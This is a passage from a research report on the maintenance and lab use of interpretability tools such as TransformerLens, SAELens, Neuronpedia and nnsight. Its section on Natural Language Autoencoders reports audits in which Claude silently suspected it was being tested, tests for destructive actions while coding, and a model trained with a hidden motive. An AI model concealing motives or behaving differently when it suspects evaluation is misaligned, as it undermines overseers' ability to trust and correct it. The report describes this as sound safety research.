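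Nanda's influence is easier to document, and it does not depend on DeepMind's money. He encouraged all three applications (Meyer's, Chanin's and the one for the Gemma Scope dashboards), so one person's view of what the field needed had a lot of influence. For TransformerLens, he wrote that he had often heard complaints about the problem Meyer wanted to solve, and that better tools would help people outside large organizations. He also disclosed that he had created the library and that several of his projects would benefit from the work, though he would not gain financially. His stake in the dashboards was more direct, because the grant would have paid an outside group to make his own team's release easier to use.

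## Who maintained the tools after their authors changed jobs?

When Neel Nanda paid for work on the third version of TransformerLens, he disclosed on Manifund that he had created the library but had not been involved in it for a while. Joseph Bloom, whose training code became SAELens, moved to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Research software often stops working after its author leaves, because the models and Python packages it depends on keep changing. TransformerLens and SAELens survived because other people took them over. Neuronpedia and nnsight have not yet faced this problem, because Johnny Lin still runs Neuronpedia, and Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and David Bau still develop nnsight at Northeastern University.

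### TransformerLens passes to Bloom and then to Meyer

Nanda was still writing code for the library in early 2023, when he was about to join DeepMind. His changes to version 1.1.0, released that February, included the option to stop a run after a chosen layer, according to Safety's *Transformer-lens*, a copy of the release notes. piwheels' *transformer-lens* dates most releases up to June 2025. Version 1.2.2 came out on 24 April 2023, and the next release came 63 days later. The slowdown was temporary, as twelve more releases followed in the second half of the year.

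Bloom had used TransformerLens for his own research on decision transformers, and the project's suggested citation now names him beside Nanda. In March 2024 Bloom was fixing the library's tests for Apple's graphics chips. He was evidently in charge of it by then, because at the end of that month he asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer with nearly 15 years' experience, to become its primary maintainer. Meyer recalls in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he started part-time at the beginning of April. Bloom had a new project to look after, SAELens, whose earliest version in piwheels' *sae-lens* is dated 6 April 2024.

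Meyer found a queue of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a maintainer has to review. Many had waited a long time for a reply. In his first month, he and the contributors dealt with all of them and merged about 30, from around 20 people, including support for Mixtral and Llama 3. Many bug reports and other requests were still unaddressed.

Updates to the library had also been breaking users' code. A notebook written for version 1.0 might not run with version 1.17, because developers had renamed or removed things. The online documentation sometimes described functions that had not yet been released. Meyer adopted semantic versioning, a convention under which only a change in the first number (from 2 to 3, say) may break existing code. He also began to hold back new code and its documentation until a release was ready.

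Release counts alone would not have revealed these problems. The developers published 18 versions in the twelve months before Meyer started and 26 in the twelve months after, according to piwheels' list, which omits a few versions. Meyer described a project that had stopped answering many of its contributors, but judged by these counts it would look like a healthy one that became somewhat busier. The clearest sign of trouble in the release dates is that only one version came out between 28 January and 28 April 2024.

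The library's accuracy also improved. In the July 2024 release notes for version 2.2.0, copied by Safety CLI, the maintainers wrote that it "greatly improves model accuracy across the board" and urged everyone to update. Researchers using earlier versions had therefore been studying models that matched the originals less closely.

Some of the library's heavy users helped repair it. Callum McDougall, who wrote a widely used set of tutorials with TransformerLens, fixed a bug in the attention code three days after version 2.2.0 came out. Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the automated search for circuits, corrected the documentation for version 2.3.0, as Safety also records. In September 2024, Snyk's *transformer-lens* listed 90 contributors. That figure includes anyone who had even one change accepted, so probably far fewer contributed regularly.

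### The funding gap and the handover to Larson

Meyer, TransformerLens's main developer, hoped in 2024 to work on the library full-time for at least a year. In 2025, he was asking the public for enough money to manage it until December, and did not know whether he would be paid in three months' time. Nanda covered two months. Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, a supporter, pointed out on Manifund that more than 500 public code repositories relied on the library. McDougall wrote there that keeping such libraries running smoothly was "a neglected and difficult task".

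Meyer also did a large share of the work. He wrote three of the six changes that TransformerLens' *Releases* lists across three versions from early 2025. Another came from the account degenfabian, probably the contributor called Fabian whom Meyer was mentoring.

Meyer later reported that a test version of TransformerLens 3 covered about 90% of what people did with version 2. His funding was due to last until the end of the year. In February 2026 Jonah Larson replaced him as primary maintainer, writing only that Meyer needed to take a step back. The end of the funding may have contributed, but neither has given that as the reason.

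The handover went well. Larson had worked with Meyer in a previous job, had followed the development of version 3 since the summer of 2025, and had contributed code since that autumn. He finished the release within about two months of taking over, while Meyer remained available to answer questions. The TransformerLens README now lists both men as maintainers at the top, but still lists only Meyer in its credits section.

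Meyer and Larson each got the job through someone they knew. That has worked twice, but it requires the outgoing maintainer to know a good engineer who will take the job on whatever terms are available. Larson's announcement does not mention who pays him, if anyone does.

Neither Meyer nor Larson came from research. Meyer called himself an outsider and interviewed about a dozen users about what they needed. Larson had spent ten years on business software and planned a permanent survey. Their background suited a library whose main problems were unreviewed code, weak tests and a design that made new models hard to add. It also meant they depended on users to tell them which features mattered for research.

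### SAELens keeps one of its maintainers

In July 2024, PyPI's *SAE Lens* page listed Bloom and David Chanin as the maintainers. By January 2026, Chanin and colleagues described the library as "actively developed by David Chanin" alone. Between those dates, Curt Tigges also decided to leave Decode Research. In February 2026, SourcePulse's *SAELens by decoderesearch*, a machine-written summary of the project, still listed Bloom, Tigges, Anthony Duong and Chanin as maintainers.

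Chanin already knew the code well when Bloom left, because he had packaged it and automated its releases. He also does research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and has a direct use for the software. Several recent additions, such as the matching pursuit SAE and the artificial data with known features, came out of this kind of research. He knows what SAE researchers need better than an outside engineer would, but he has to divide his time between maintenance and research, and fixing old bugs is less interesting to a researcher than working on new methods.

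Developers released 114 versions of SAELens between April and December 2024, about 13 a month. The rate fell to about five a month in the first half of 2025, but they were also rewriting the library then, so the slowdown may not reflect a loss of people. They released the first test version of SAELens 6 on 26 April and the finished version on 14 July. The longest gap between full releases, 32 days, came just before the rewrite was finished. DepScope, an index of software packages, listed 239 versions in its *sae-lens* entry by 1 May 2026. Roughly 90 of them came out in the nine and a half months after piwheels' list ends, more than nine a month, with Chanin as the main developer.

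SAELens gained only about eight contributors in a year when it released dozens of versions. Snyk's *sae-lens* listed 50 contributors in December 2024, and the project's GitHub page showed 58 a year later.

### Neuronpedia and nnsight keep their founders

Lin still ran Neuronpedia in January 2026, when it was nearly 1,000 days old. The site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, has twelve posts from 31 March 2025 to 15 October 2026. The longest gap was the 98 days before the November 2025 post, whose subtitle was "We Waited Too Long to Release an Update Post". Most of the posts announced working additions to the site, though blog posts are a poor measure of maintenance.

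Fiotto-Kaufman wrote code for nnsight's earliest releases, and in January 2026 Chanin and colleagues thanked him and Bau for their "tireless work" on it. nnsight had 118 versions by March 2026, and version 0.8.4 followed on 23 November. Samuel Marks, one of the twenty people who wrote the paper on nnsight and NDIF, went to Anthropic. Unlike Nanda's departure, his didn't require anyone to take the project over, because he was one member of a large team and Fiotto-Kaufman was the main developer.

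nnsight has kept the same developers, but its layer outputs have changed, so an old notebook may no longer give the same results. TransformerLens has changed maintainer three times and still runs most old notebooks, because Meyer adopted a compatibility rule and Larson followed it. Someone trying to repeat an experiment from two years ago may benefit more from that rule than from the original author still being around.

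### Comparing the release histories

The totals in the table come from DepScope and may include test versions. The averages cover the period from each tool's first release to the date of the count.

| Tool | Versions | Counted in | Average per month | Longest gap between full releases | Downloads per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | 63 | April 2026 | 1.6 | 63 to 84 days (to June 2025) | 19,350 |
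| SAELens | 239 | May 2026 | 9.6 | 32 days (to July 2025) | 18,241 |
| nnsight | 118 | March 2026 | 4.1 | Not known | 6,807 |

The gap for TransformerLens is a range because piwheels omits some versions. It lists no releases between 20 February and 15 May 2025, which would make the gap 84 days, but the developers released at least version 2.15.1 in that time.

SAELens automatically publishes a version whenever its developers merge a new feature or a fix, and it published four on 22 October 2024. TransformerLens' maintainers collect changes and release them together, so the difference in release counts does not mean SAELens got six times as much maintenance; it did not. The counts are more useful for following one tool over time. DepScope lists only eleven more versions of *transformer-lens* than piwheels did in June 2025, and two of those were 3.0 and 3.1. The rate of releases therefore fell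 by at least half in the ten months before May 2026, compared with 2024. Most of the effort was going into version 3, so users of version 2 got fewer updates while they waited.

Recent activity suggests that people were still working on TransformerLens and SAELens in 2026. SourcePulse's *TransformerLens by TransformerLensOrg* recorded 36 pull requests and four new issues (bug reports or requests) in 30 days in April. For SAELens, the February figures were 22 pull requests and four new issues. These numbers don't show how many old issues remained open. Larson was still working through a backlog of pull requests when he released version 3.

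### What kept the tools going

All three libraries started under one person's GitHub account and later moved to a group account. Links in the TransformerLens release notes lead to Nanda's account in spring 2024 and to TransformerLensOrg by July. SAELens moved from Bloom's account to Decode Research's, and nnsight moved from Fiotto-Kaufman's to NDIF's. A group account can have several owners, so a new maintainer can change the code without the previous maintainer's password or goodwill. Moving to a group account is free, and it made the later handovers much easier.

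The projects otherwise relied on different arrangements. TransformerLens had a successor maintainer, Meyer, who was paid for at least part of his time. Although he worked part-time in his first months, the results suggest that paying someone to do the neglected work was effective. The arrangement depends on continued grants.

SAELens belongs to Decode Research, a nonprofit that kept operating after Bloom and Tigges left. It could hold the code, apply for money and keep the library connected to Neuronpedia, which uses it heavily, but it could not supply a new developer by itself. When Tigges decided to leave, Nanda, who was outside the organization, asked Chanin to apply for a grant.

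nnsight has a university team and a federal award that runs until April 2028. This is the most secure arrangement of the three, because several people can share the work and plan years ahead. It also has a known end date, when NDIF will need new money for its staff and its service at the same moment.

Nanda's continued interest helped both TransformerLens and SAELens after he stopped writing code. He knew what users complained about and could direct money to people who might fix it. This support is informal and depends on one busy person at a frontier lab who has no obligation to provide it.

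### One or two people per tool

DepScope lists a single maintainer for SAELens on PyPI, and PyPI lists the package under Chanin's account. He may be the only person with full control over what users install, though he doesn't necessarily write all the code. If he left suddenly, Decode Research could still publish the code under another name, but every project that depends on the old name would have to switch.

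A failure in one tool could also spread to another. SAELens requires TransformerLens, so installing SAELens normally downloads both. The two had similar weekly downloads, 18,241 and 19,350, so most TransformerLens downloads may have come through SAELens. Automated systems also download packages repeatedly, so neither number is a count of people. If TransformerLens stopped working with new versions of Python, SAELens would break too until someone removed the dependency. The SAELens developers have reduced this risk by making trained SAEs work with other backends.

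Neuronpedia is the least tested of the four, because nobody has had to run the site without Lin. It is also harder to hand over than a library. Users of an abandoned library can keep their copy, but a website needs someone to pay for its servers and repair them. SAELens was the only public repository on Decode Research's GitHub account in November 2025, so Neuronpedia's code was kept elsewhere. Others could start a copy, but they would need to learn to run a large service with terabytes of data.

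AI systems have made small teams more productive. The notes for version 6.20.0 in SAELens' *Releases* include "clauded temporal SAE integration", which presumably means a developer used Claude to write it. Larson wants Claude to draft the code for new models in TransformerLens. This should help one person keep up with the field, but someone still has to check the results, because an error in interpretability software can produce numbers that look reasonable.

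### Several backends for the same models

In spring 2024, TransformerLens and SAELens avoided duplicating work. TransformerLens had just added a class for attaching SAEs to a model, but Meyer removed it right before version 2.0 because it fitted better in SAELens. Bloom had founded SAELens and recruited Meyer, so the two could settle the matter directly.

By autumn 2026, the tools overlapped much more. Version 3 of TransformerLens, nnsight with Clément Dumas's nnterp, and Lin's interp-engine all give access to open-weight models under standard names, but each uses its own set. interp-engine runs on vLLM, which nnsight already had a wrapper for. When a new model family appears, developers may have to describe its structure separately for each system and then test each one.

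New tools also keep appearing. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) wrote that AI models had made it possible to build an interpretability tool for a few dollars, but that such tools were hard to find. They also opened a public directory of these tools. One project they featured, InterpKit, offers one-line experiments on any Hugging Face model. Maintaining a tool for years costs far more than building a first version, and the number of people willing to do it has not grown as quickly as the number of tools.

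Neuronpedia's decision to build interp-engine is the case of overlap that creates the most work. In January 2026, Chanin and colleagues wrote that they looked forward to working more deeply with the nnsight team. Seven months later, Lin replaced the site's backends with his own. The site needed speed, and he can now also fix faults himself instead of waiting for another project, but his small team has to keep up with every change in vLLM while also running the website. The decision could prove worthwhile if interp-engine attracts outside contributors, but if it remains mainly Lin's work, the site will depend on him even more.

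Overlap between the tools has some value for research. If two backends give different results for the same model, at least one is wrong, and Lin reported finding faults in other engines this way. Users can also switch to another tool when one falls behind. Michael Hanna, Fiotto-Kaufman and Chanin also worked across projects to extend circuit-tracer, an Anthropic library, to run on nnsight.

### Did maintenance fail anywhere?

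A tool can reasonably be called unmaintained if, for six months or more, it did not work with current software, nobody replied to contributors, or nobody fixed known errors that produce wrong results. The six-month threshold is a judgement, but that is long enough to disrupt a typical research project.

No tool is known to have stopped working for that long. SAELens and nnsight kept getting new releases, Neuronpedia stayed online and gained models, and TransformerLens had no gap longer than 84 days up to June 2025.

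TransformerLens came closest to failing the test on replies. Meyer wrote that many pull requests had waited "for quite some time" before April 2024. If that means six months, the library met the definition of failure on replies while it was still publishing regularly. The developers fixed some serious errors, but the accuracy problems corrected in version 2.2.0 had already reached users in earlier releases, and reports of wrong output continued into 2025.

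The library was weakest at keeping up with new models, where by Larson's account it lagged behind the field. Neuronpedia used nnsight for several of them before version 3 was ready. Researchers who wanted to study the newest open-weight models often had to use another tool, though those studying GPT-2 would hardly have noticed a problem. The original design caused much of the lag. The funding gap probably prolonged it, because the replacement took more than a year and had only one or two main developers at a time.

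## Which lab projects have used the outside tools?

All four tools have had a part in projects that frontier labs published. But people can mean several things when they say that a lab "uses" a tool, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others. There are four grades of use:

- Import: code that the lab releases loads the library and depends on it.
- Publication: the lab's results appear in the tool's format or on its website.
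- Collaboration: people at the lab work with the tool's maintainers.
- Production use: the lab runs the tool on its own production models.

A project can have several grades of use, and having one doesn't imply another. A lab could run nnsight on a production model without telling anyone at NDIF, and Neuronpedia can host features from a lab whose staff never visit the site. Each grade also needs different evidence. Anyone can check an import by reading the code, and announcements usually mention publication and collaboration, but only the lab can confirm production use.

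### circuit-tracer and its two backends

The clearest example of a lab project using the outside tools is circuit-tracer, a library for finding out how a model arrived at its next word. Anthropic's researchers had developed the method on Claude, and on 29 May 2025 the company released a version for open-weight models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic Fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library, with mentorship from company researchers Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, and Lin called this the site's first collaboration with Anthropic.

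Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe how the *circuit-tracer* library works. The user supplies a prompt, a model and transcoders for all of its MLPs. The program finds which transcoder features were active and how much each contributed to later features and to the predicted word. It presents the result as an attribution graph, with weighted arrows connecting nodes for tokens, features and candidate next words. Extra "error" nodes represent whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce.

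To calculate the weights exactly, the program holds the model's attention patterns and LayerNorm divisors at the values they had on this prompt. An earlier feature's effect on a later feature's input is then linear. Suppose feature s has activation a_s and direction d_s, and the encoder of feature t multiplies its input by the row e_t. In the simplest kind of transcoder, the direct effect of s on t is

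effect(s → t) = a_s × (e_t · J d_s)

where J is the matrix that carries a change in the residual stream from the place where s writes to the place where t reads. If a_s is 2, d_s is (1, 0), e_t is (0.5, 1) and J changes nothing, the effect is 2 × 0.5 = 1. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to trace a result back through the network, gives the effects of all earlier nodes on t. An older method deleted each active feature in turn and reran the model every time.

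The program therefore has to read activations at many places and hold some of them fixed, and `HookedTransformer` already supports both. By default, circuit-tracer's central class, `ReplacementModel`, is a subclass of `HookedTransformer`, so it inherits all the hook points, and users can run any TransformerLens intervention on it. A fault in `HookedTransformer` can also become a fault in circuit-tracer. The user who got different results from Llama 3.1 8B with one prompt and with several was using `ReplacementModel`.

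By November 2025, Hanna and colleagues had added nnsight as a second backend, with help from three members of the nnsight team. With this backend, `ReplacementModel` is a subclass of nnsight's `LanguageModel` and accepts any language model on Hugging Face. They called the backend experimental. It was slower than the first and could not move parts of the model out of GPU memory during the calculation.

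In January 2026, Chanin and colleagues announced version 0.3.1 of the library, in which the nnsight backend let Neuronpedia trace circuits in Gemma 3. They wrote that the library now worked with "any" model if the user supplied a simple mapping of names. The user also needs transcoders for that model, which are expensive to train, so in practice the choice of models is much narrower.

The circuit-tracer package on PyPI is less reliable evidence about dependencies because someone uploaded it from a personal copy of the repository, but its instructions match the paper. They list TransformerLens as the default and nnsight as a requirement for Gemma 3. The citation on the PyPI page points to Decode Research's GitHub account, whereas the paper pointed to one called safety-research. Decode Research apparently now maintains the code as well as hosting the results.

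Hanna and colleagues tested the library by repeating experiments that Anthropic had done on Claude. They asked Gemma 2 2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found features for Texas linking "Dallas" to "Austin". They then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set features for California to ten times their usual strength. This lowered the probability of "Austin" from 0.441 to 0.087 and made "Sacramento" the most likely answer, at 0.303. The result is good evidence that Gemma works out the state before the answer, as Claude had seemed to do.

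A project with Anthropic's name on it imports TransformerLens to work with Gemma, Llama and Qwen, but this is little evidence of what software was used to trace Claude. The Fellows wrote new code because no public implementation of the tracing method existed. The only part they took from Anthropic was the graph viewer, which the company had already released.

### Natural Language Autoencoders

A Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models. One describes an activation in ordinary words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

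Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, published on 7 May 2026, reports that the company had already used NLAs in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing those models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes several cases from the audits.

In one case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed the word to "champagne". The descriptions led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

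Other findings are harder to check. On a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected a test, though it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not compare these figures with what the model "really" believed, but the rate fell when they made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the descriptions reflected real suspicion.

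Anthropic also used NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motive. An automated investigator using NLAs identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data that caused it, compared with less than 3% using other tools. NLA descriptions can include made-up details. One mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and try to confirm them in other ways.

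The training code and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for open-weight models were made public. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that Neuronpedia was running two of these NLAs, which Anthropic had trained for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. By default, programmers could request up to 120 explanations an hour, each covering at most 16 tokens, for a total of 1,920 tokens an hour. At that rate, a 10,000-token transcript would take more than five hours. Researchers could ask for a higher limit.

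Outsiders have since trained their own NLAs. Caleb DeLeeuw made them for a small Gemma 4 model on a consumer graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory, and Andy Xu made one for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Lin and Chanin found Xu's surprisingly usable for simple concepts but could not get it to show the model planning a rhyme, as Opus 4.6 did in an example Anthropic used to introduce the method. Someone who tries NLAs on Neuronpedia is testing the method on a much weaker model, and may underestimate or overestimate how well it works on Claude.

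Neuronpedia contributes through publication and collaboration. Chanin trained SAEs to experiment with earlier NLA models, so Decode Research probably had access to some of them before the release. He and Lin found that an NLA can produce passable labels for some SAE features, though they called the experiment "super unscientific" and didn't know why it worked.

There is no sign that Neuronpedia was used in the audits. To describe Claude's activations on the public site, Anthropic would have had to send the activations and an NLA made from Claude to an outside organization. A private copy of Neuronpedia would avoid this, but Anthropic has not reported having one. The public and internal versions may also differ in software. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they used GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, for the open models, which slightly suggests that they trained the Claude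 versions differently.

### Anthropic's other releases on Neuronpedia

Three more Anthropic projects reached the public through Neuronpedia in 2026. The Assistant Axis, released in January, is a way to measure how far a chatbot has drifted from its usual helpful character and limit the drift by capping activations. Visitors could talk to an ordinary Llama 70B and a capped one side by side. Chanin and colleagues reported that the capped model was less likely to give harmful or flattering answers, but invited people to try to break it.

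The demonstration probably ran on nnsight from January, and on interp-engine once Lin had switched the site's backends by the end of August. Hosting should not count as Anthropic's use of the underlying software, because the switch involved no code changes at the company.

As of June, Neuronpedia uses HeadVis, Anthropic's tool for examining attention heads, for its pages on heads in 37 models. Lin and Chanin (2026) explain in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that visitors can rank heads by scores Neuronpedia has already computed. Lin and Chanin used this ranking to find an induction head in Qwen 3.5 0.8B that followed the repeated name of a beetle, *Glenea anticepunctata*.

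They counted 192 heads in that model, eight in each of 24 layers. A month later they corrected the site's numbering, because Qwen 3.5 has full attention only in every fourth layer, which would leave 48 full-attention heads. The error was harmless for most visitors, but it shows that adapting a lab's tool to open-weight models requires knowledge of each model, some of which Neuronpedia's team supplied.

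The Jacobian Lens followed in July. In *Welcome to the J-Space*, Lin and Chanin (2026) ask a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens shows "spiders" as the top concept inside the model, although the model never writes the word. Within a week of the launch, Neuronpedia had gone from two models to twelve and offered ready-made lenses for 36. According to their Hugging Face page, these lenses were made with Anthropic's own Jacobian Lens library, so in this case the outside group depends on the lab's code.

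Anthropic has published code for the Assistant Axis, NLAs and the Jacobian Lens. The announcements do not mention TransformerLens, nnsight or SAELens as part of that code, but announcements seldom list dependencies, so this is only weak evidence that the code doesn't import them. Until someone shows that it does, these projects count only as publication and, in most cases, collaboration.

### Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope

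Google DeepMind worked with Neuronpedia almost a year before Anthropic did. DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, published on 31 July 2024, announced more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, containing over 30 million features. The announcement links to an interactive demonstration on Neuronpedia and thanks Lin, Bloom and Tigges for their help with it. DeepMind trained the SAEs, and Neuronpedia let people explore them without writing code.

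DeepMind was unusually open about its own software. It released Mishax, an in-house tool, and wrote that Mishax had enabled much of the interpretability work behind Gemma Scope. For that project, DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. That is more than a thousand times the 18 terabytes SAELens would need to store one layer's activations for 2 billion tokens from Gemma 2 2B. Training the SAEs took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B.

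Gemma Scope 2 covers ten Gemma 3 models. Neuronpedia again built the demonstration and the search, and was still adding dashboards and explanations in late January 2026. DeepMind also published a tutorial notebook, and its release page lists SAELens as the library for loading the collection. That listing is the strongest public link between DeepMind and one of the three libraries. It shows that DeepMind expects other people to use SAELens, but its own staff may load the SAEs with something else.

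The outside tools also let labs build on each other's work. With circuit-tracer, Anthropic's Fellows reproduced an Anthropic method on Google's Gemma. The first Gemma graphs used transcoders that DeepMind had trained for Gemma Scope, and the work was done in TransformerLens, the library that Nanda started.

### OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta

Neuronpedia hosts material on several OpenAI models, but much of it was made by other people and isn't part of an OpenAI project. Bloom trained the early SAEs for GPT-2 small, and the Jacobian Lens for gpt-oss uses Anthropic's method. The SAEs for gpt-oss-20B come from the researcher Andy Arditi, according to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*.

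A release from April 2026 was a collaboration between OpenAI and Lin and colleagues. OpenAI had trained a small model to write Python with most of its weights set to zero, so that researchers could follow the few remaining connections. Lin and colleagues built a viewer for the model and dashboards that show the strongest negative activations beside the strongest positive ones, because both carry meaning in this model. For example, one neuron responds to the keyword `for` in one direction and to the function `sorted` in the other.

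They also had to replace their usual method of explaining features, which gave labels such as "snippets of code" for nearly everything, and to simplify a dataset that contained words the model had never seen. They warned that the work was not fully validated. OpenAI's researchers and Neuronpedia's team worked together on the project, but it used a research model that has little in common with the models behind ChatGPT.

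By June 2026, Neuronpedia listed 14 new SAEs from various sources, including three from Alibaba's Qwen Scope for Qwen 3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Chanin got the May additions to load in SAELens. Lin and Chanin credit Qwen Scope in their lists but mention no joint work with Alibaba. Neuronpedia can host a public SAE without help from its makers, so a lab's name on the site may mean only that the lab published something.

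Meta is connected to the outside tools through circuit-tracer. A paper from Zhao and others at Meta used TopK transcoders, which circuit-tracer did not yet support. Hanna and Zheng Zhao added the support, and Lin and colleagues announced it in April 2026. Loading those transcoders in circuit-tracer also requires TransformerLens or nnsight, but Lin and colleagues do not say which backend Meta's researchers used.

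### The projects compared

The dates are those of the release or, where the tool came in later, of the announcement that mentions it.

| Project | Lab | Date | Outside tool | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | July 2024 | Neuronpedia | Publication, collaboration | Statement by Google DeepMind |
| circuit-tracer | Anthropic, through its Fellows | May 2025 | TransformerLens | Import | Code structure described by Hanna and colleagues |
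| circuit-tracer | Anthropic, through its Fellows | May 2025 | Neuronpedia | Publication, collaboration | Statement by Anthropic |
| circuit-tracer | Anthropic, through its Fellows | November 2025 | nnsight | Import, collaboration | Code structure described by Hanna and colleagues |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | January 2026 | Neuronpedia, SAELens | Publication; collaboration with Neuronpedia | Statement by Chanin and colleagues; DeepMind's release page |
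| Assistant Axis | Anthropic | January 2026 | Neuronpedia | Publication, collaboration | Statement by Chanin and colleagues |
| Weight-sparse model | OpenAI | April 2026 | Neuronpedia | Publication, collaboration | Statement by Lin and colleagues |
| TopK transcoders | Meta | April 2026 | TransformerLens or nnsight, through circuit-tracer | Publication in circuit-tracer's format | Statement by Lin and colleagues |
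| Natural Language Autoencoders | Anthropic | May 2026 | Neuronpedia | Publication, collaboration | Statements by Anthropic and Lin and Chanin |
| Qwen Scope | Alibaba | May 2026 | Neuronpedia, SAELens | Publication, perhaps without Alibaba's involvement | Listing by Lin and Chanin |
| HeadVis | Anthropic | June 2026 | Neuronpedia | Publication, collaboration | Statement by Lin and Chanin |
| Jacobian Lens | Anthropic | July 2026 | Neuronpedia | Publication; collaboration likely | Statement by Lin and Chanin |

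None of these projects is known to have run an outside tool on a production model. The NLA project comes closest, but Anthropic ran its own method on Claude and gave Neuronpedia the versions for other companies' models. Only circuit-tracer is confirmed to import outside tools.

Neuronpedia appears far more often than the libraries, partly because its website is easy to see, while a lab can install a library such as TransformerLens without the maintainers finding out. It is also partly because much of the evidence comes from Neuronpedia's own blog, whose writers have an incentive to mention their work with labs.

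### What lab researchers say they use

Lab researchers' own accounts of the tools they use every day would be better evidence, but few are public. When Anthropic released circuit-tracer, it wrote that "we've already used these tools" to study Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. This is first-hand evidence of use, but only on small open-weight models and in a project led by Anthropic Fellows.

Nanda disclosed that several of his projects would benefit from version 3 of TransformerLens. This makes it likely that people around him used the library, but it does not show that DeepMind's staff did, because those projects could include research he supervised outside DeepMind.

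In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research published a joint review of circuit tracing. Lin (2025) announced it on Neuronpedia's blog in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. The main contributors included Nanda, along with Anthropic's Lindsey and Ameisen. In the review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues encouraged readers to make their own graphs with circuit-tracer or on Neuronpedia, where people had already generated more than 7,000.

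The review is strong evidence that staff at two frontier labs knew these tools and thought them good enough to recommend. But researchers often recommend simpler tools to newcomers than they use themselves. The contributors noted that the behaviours studied in small open models were often less "exciting" than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so researchers who could work on Claude had a reason to do so.

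### How far the evidence goes

Circuit-tracer is some evidence, though not proof, that Anthropic's staff work with TransformerLens. Lindsey and Ameisen, who are on the staff, mentored the project and co-authored the paper, and the tool's design inherits from `HookedTransformer`. However, Hanna and Piotrowski did the work as Fellows, and Hanna gave the University of Amsterdam as his affiliation. A Fellow from a university is likely to know the public tools already and has good reason to choose them for software that outsiders will run. Lindsey and Ameisen could have approved that choice and still used something else for Claude.

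The lack of evidence for production use is also hard to interpret, because private use might not be visible publicly. An engineer could install TransformerLens on a company server, adapt it to the company's models and fix its bugs in a private copy, and nothing public would change except perhaps a download count. Released code is easier to check because anyone can read it, so a careful search of a repository that found no import would be strong evidence that the code doesn't use the tool.

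Published accounts of work on production models may not reveal whether a lab used the outside tools. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that they checked their findings on Claude with steering, attribution graphs and inspection of the training data. A researcher could do the first two with an outside library or with software that only Anthropic has.

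## What do the labs run on their own models, and why?

In April 2026, Anthropic was still recruiting engineers to work on Garcon, the tool its researchers used in 2021 to read and edit activations. The first sample project in its job advertisement for a *Research Engineer, Interpretability* begins with the words "Building Garcon". The April 2024 version of the advertisement described Garcon as a way to access a model's internals from a Jupyter notebook. The 2026 version doesn't mention the notebook and describes Garcon as a tool for instrumenting models and extracting their activations. The new wording suggests that Anthropic didn't just copy the line from an old advertisement. Anthropic probably still uses some descendant of Garcon, though outsiders can't tell how much of the 2021 code survives.

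Job advertisements and engineering posts are the main public evidence about the labs' own software. Anthropic has disclosed the most, Google DeepMind has explained a few of its tools in detail, and OpenAI's fullest disclosure is probably a tool for GPT-2 that it released in 2024. None has listed everything its researchers use, so even a lab that has disclosed its own system may also use an outside library.

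### Anthropic's inference software and viewer

Anthropic wrote in 2026 that its interpretability team "runs a customized inference stack", its own version of the software that runs a model. The team needs services that can edit activations mid-run, for example to add a steering vector. It also wanted a system for steering models at scale, similar to Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic strengthened Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. By its own account, Anthropic has in-house equivalents of the main functions of TransformerLens and nnsight.

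Anthropic also has a feature viewer, its equivalent of Neuronpedia's dashboards. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) explains how the company prepared the viewer's data, in a calculation that covered 100 million tokens and millions of features. Anthropic had already saved the model's activations in S3, Amazon's cloud storage, so it did not have to run the model again.

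Each job took one slice of the text and one group of features. It kept the strongest examples for each feature, plus ten times as many random ones. Other jobs then merged the results from all the slices. The viewer also shows how active a feature is on the words around each example. The activations for those words were scattered across the dataset, so Anthropic added a step that sorted them into a separate file for each group of features.

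Neuronpedia's dashboards for Gemma 3 27B drew on a similar amount of text, and the site handles tens of millions of features. Timing is therefore a better explanation than size for why Anthropic built its own viewer. Anthropic published a feature browser with a paper in October 2023, months before Johnny Lin turned Neuronpedia from a game into a platform for SAE research.

### Storing and shuffling activations

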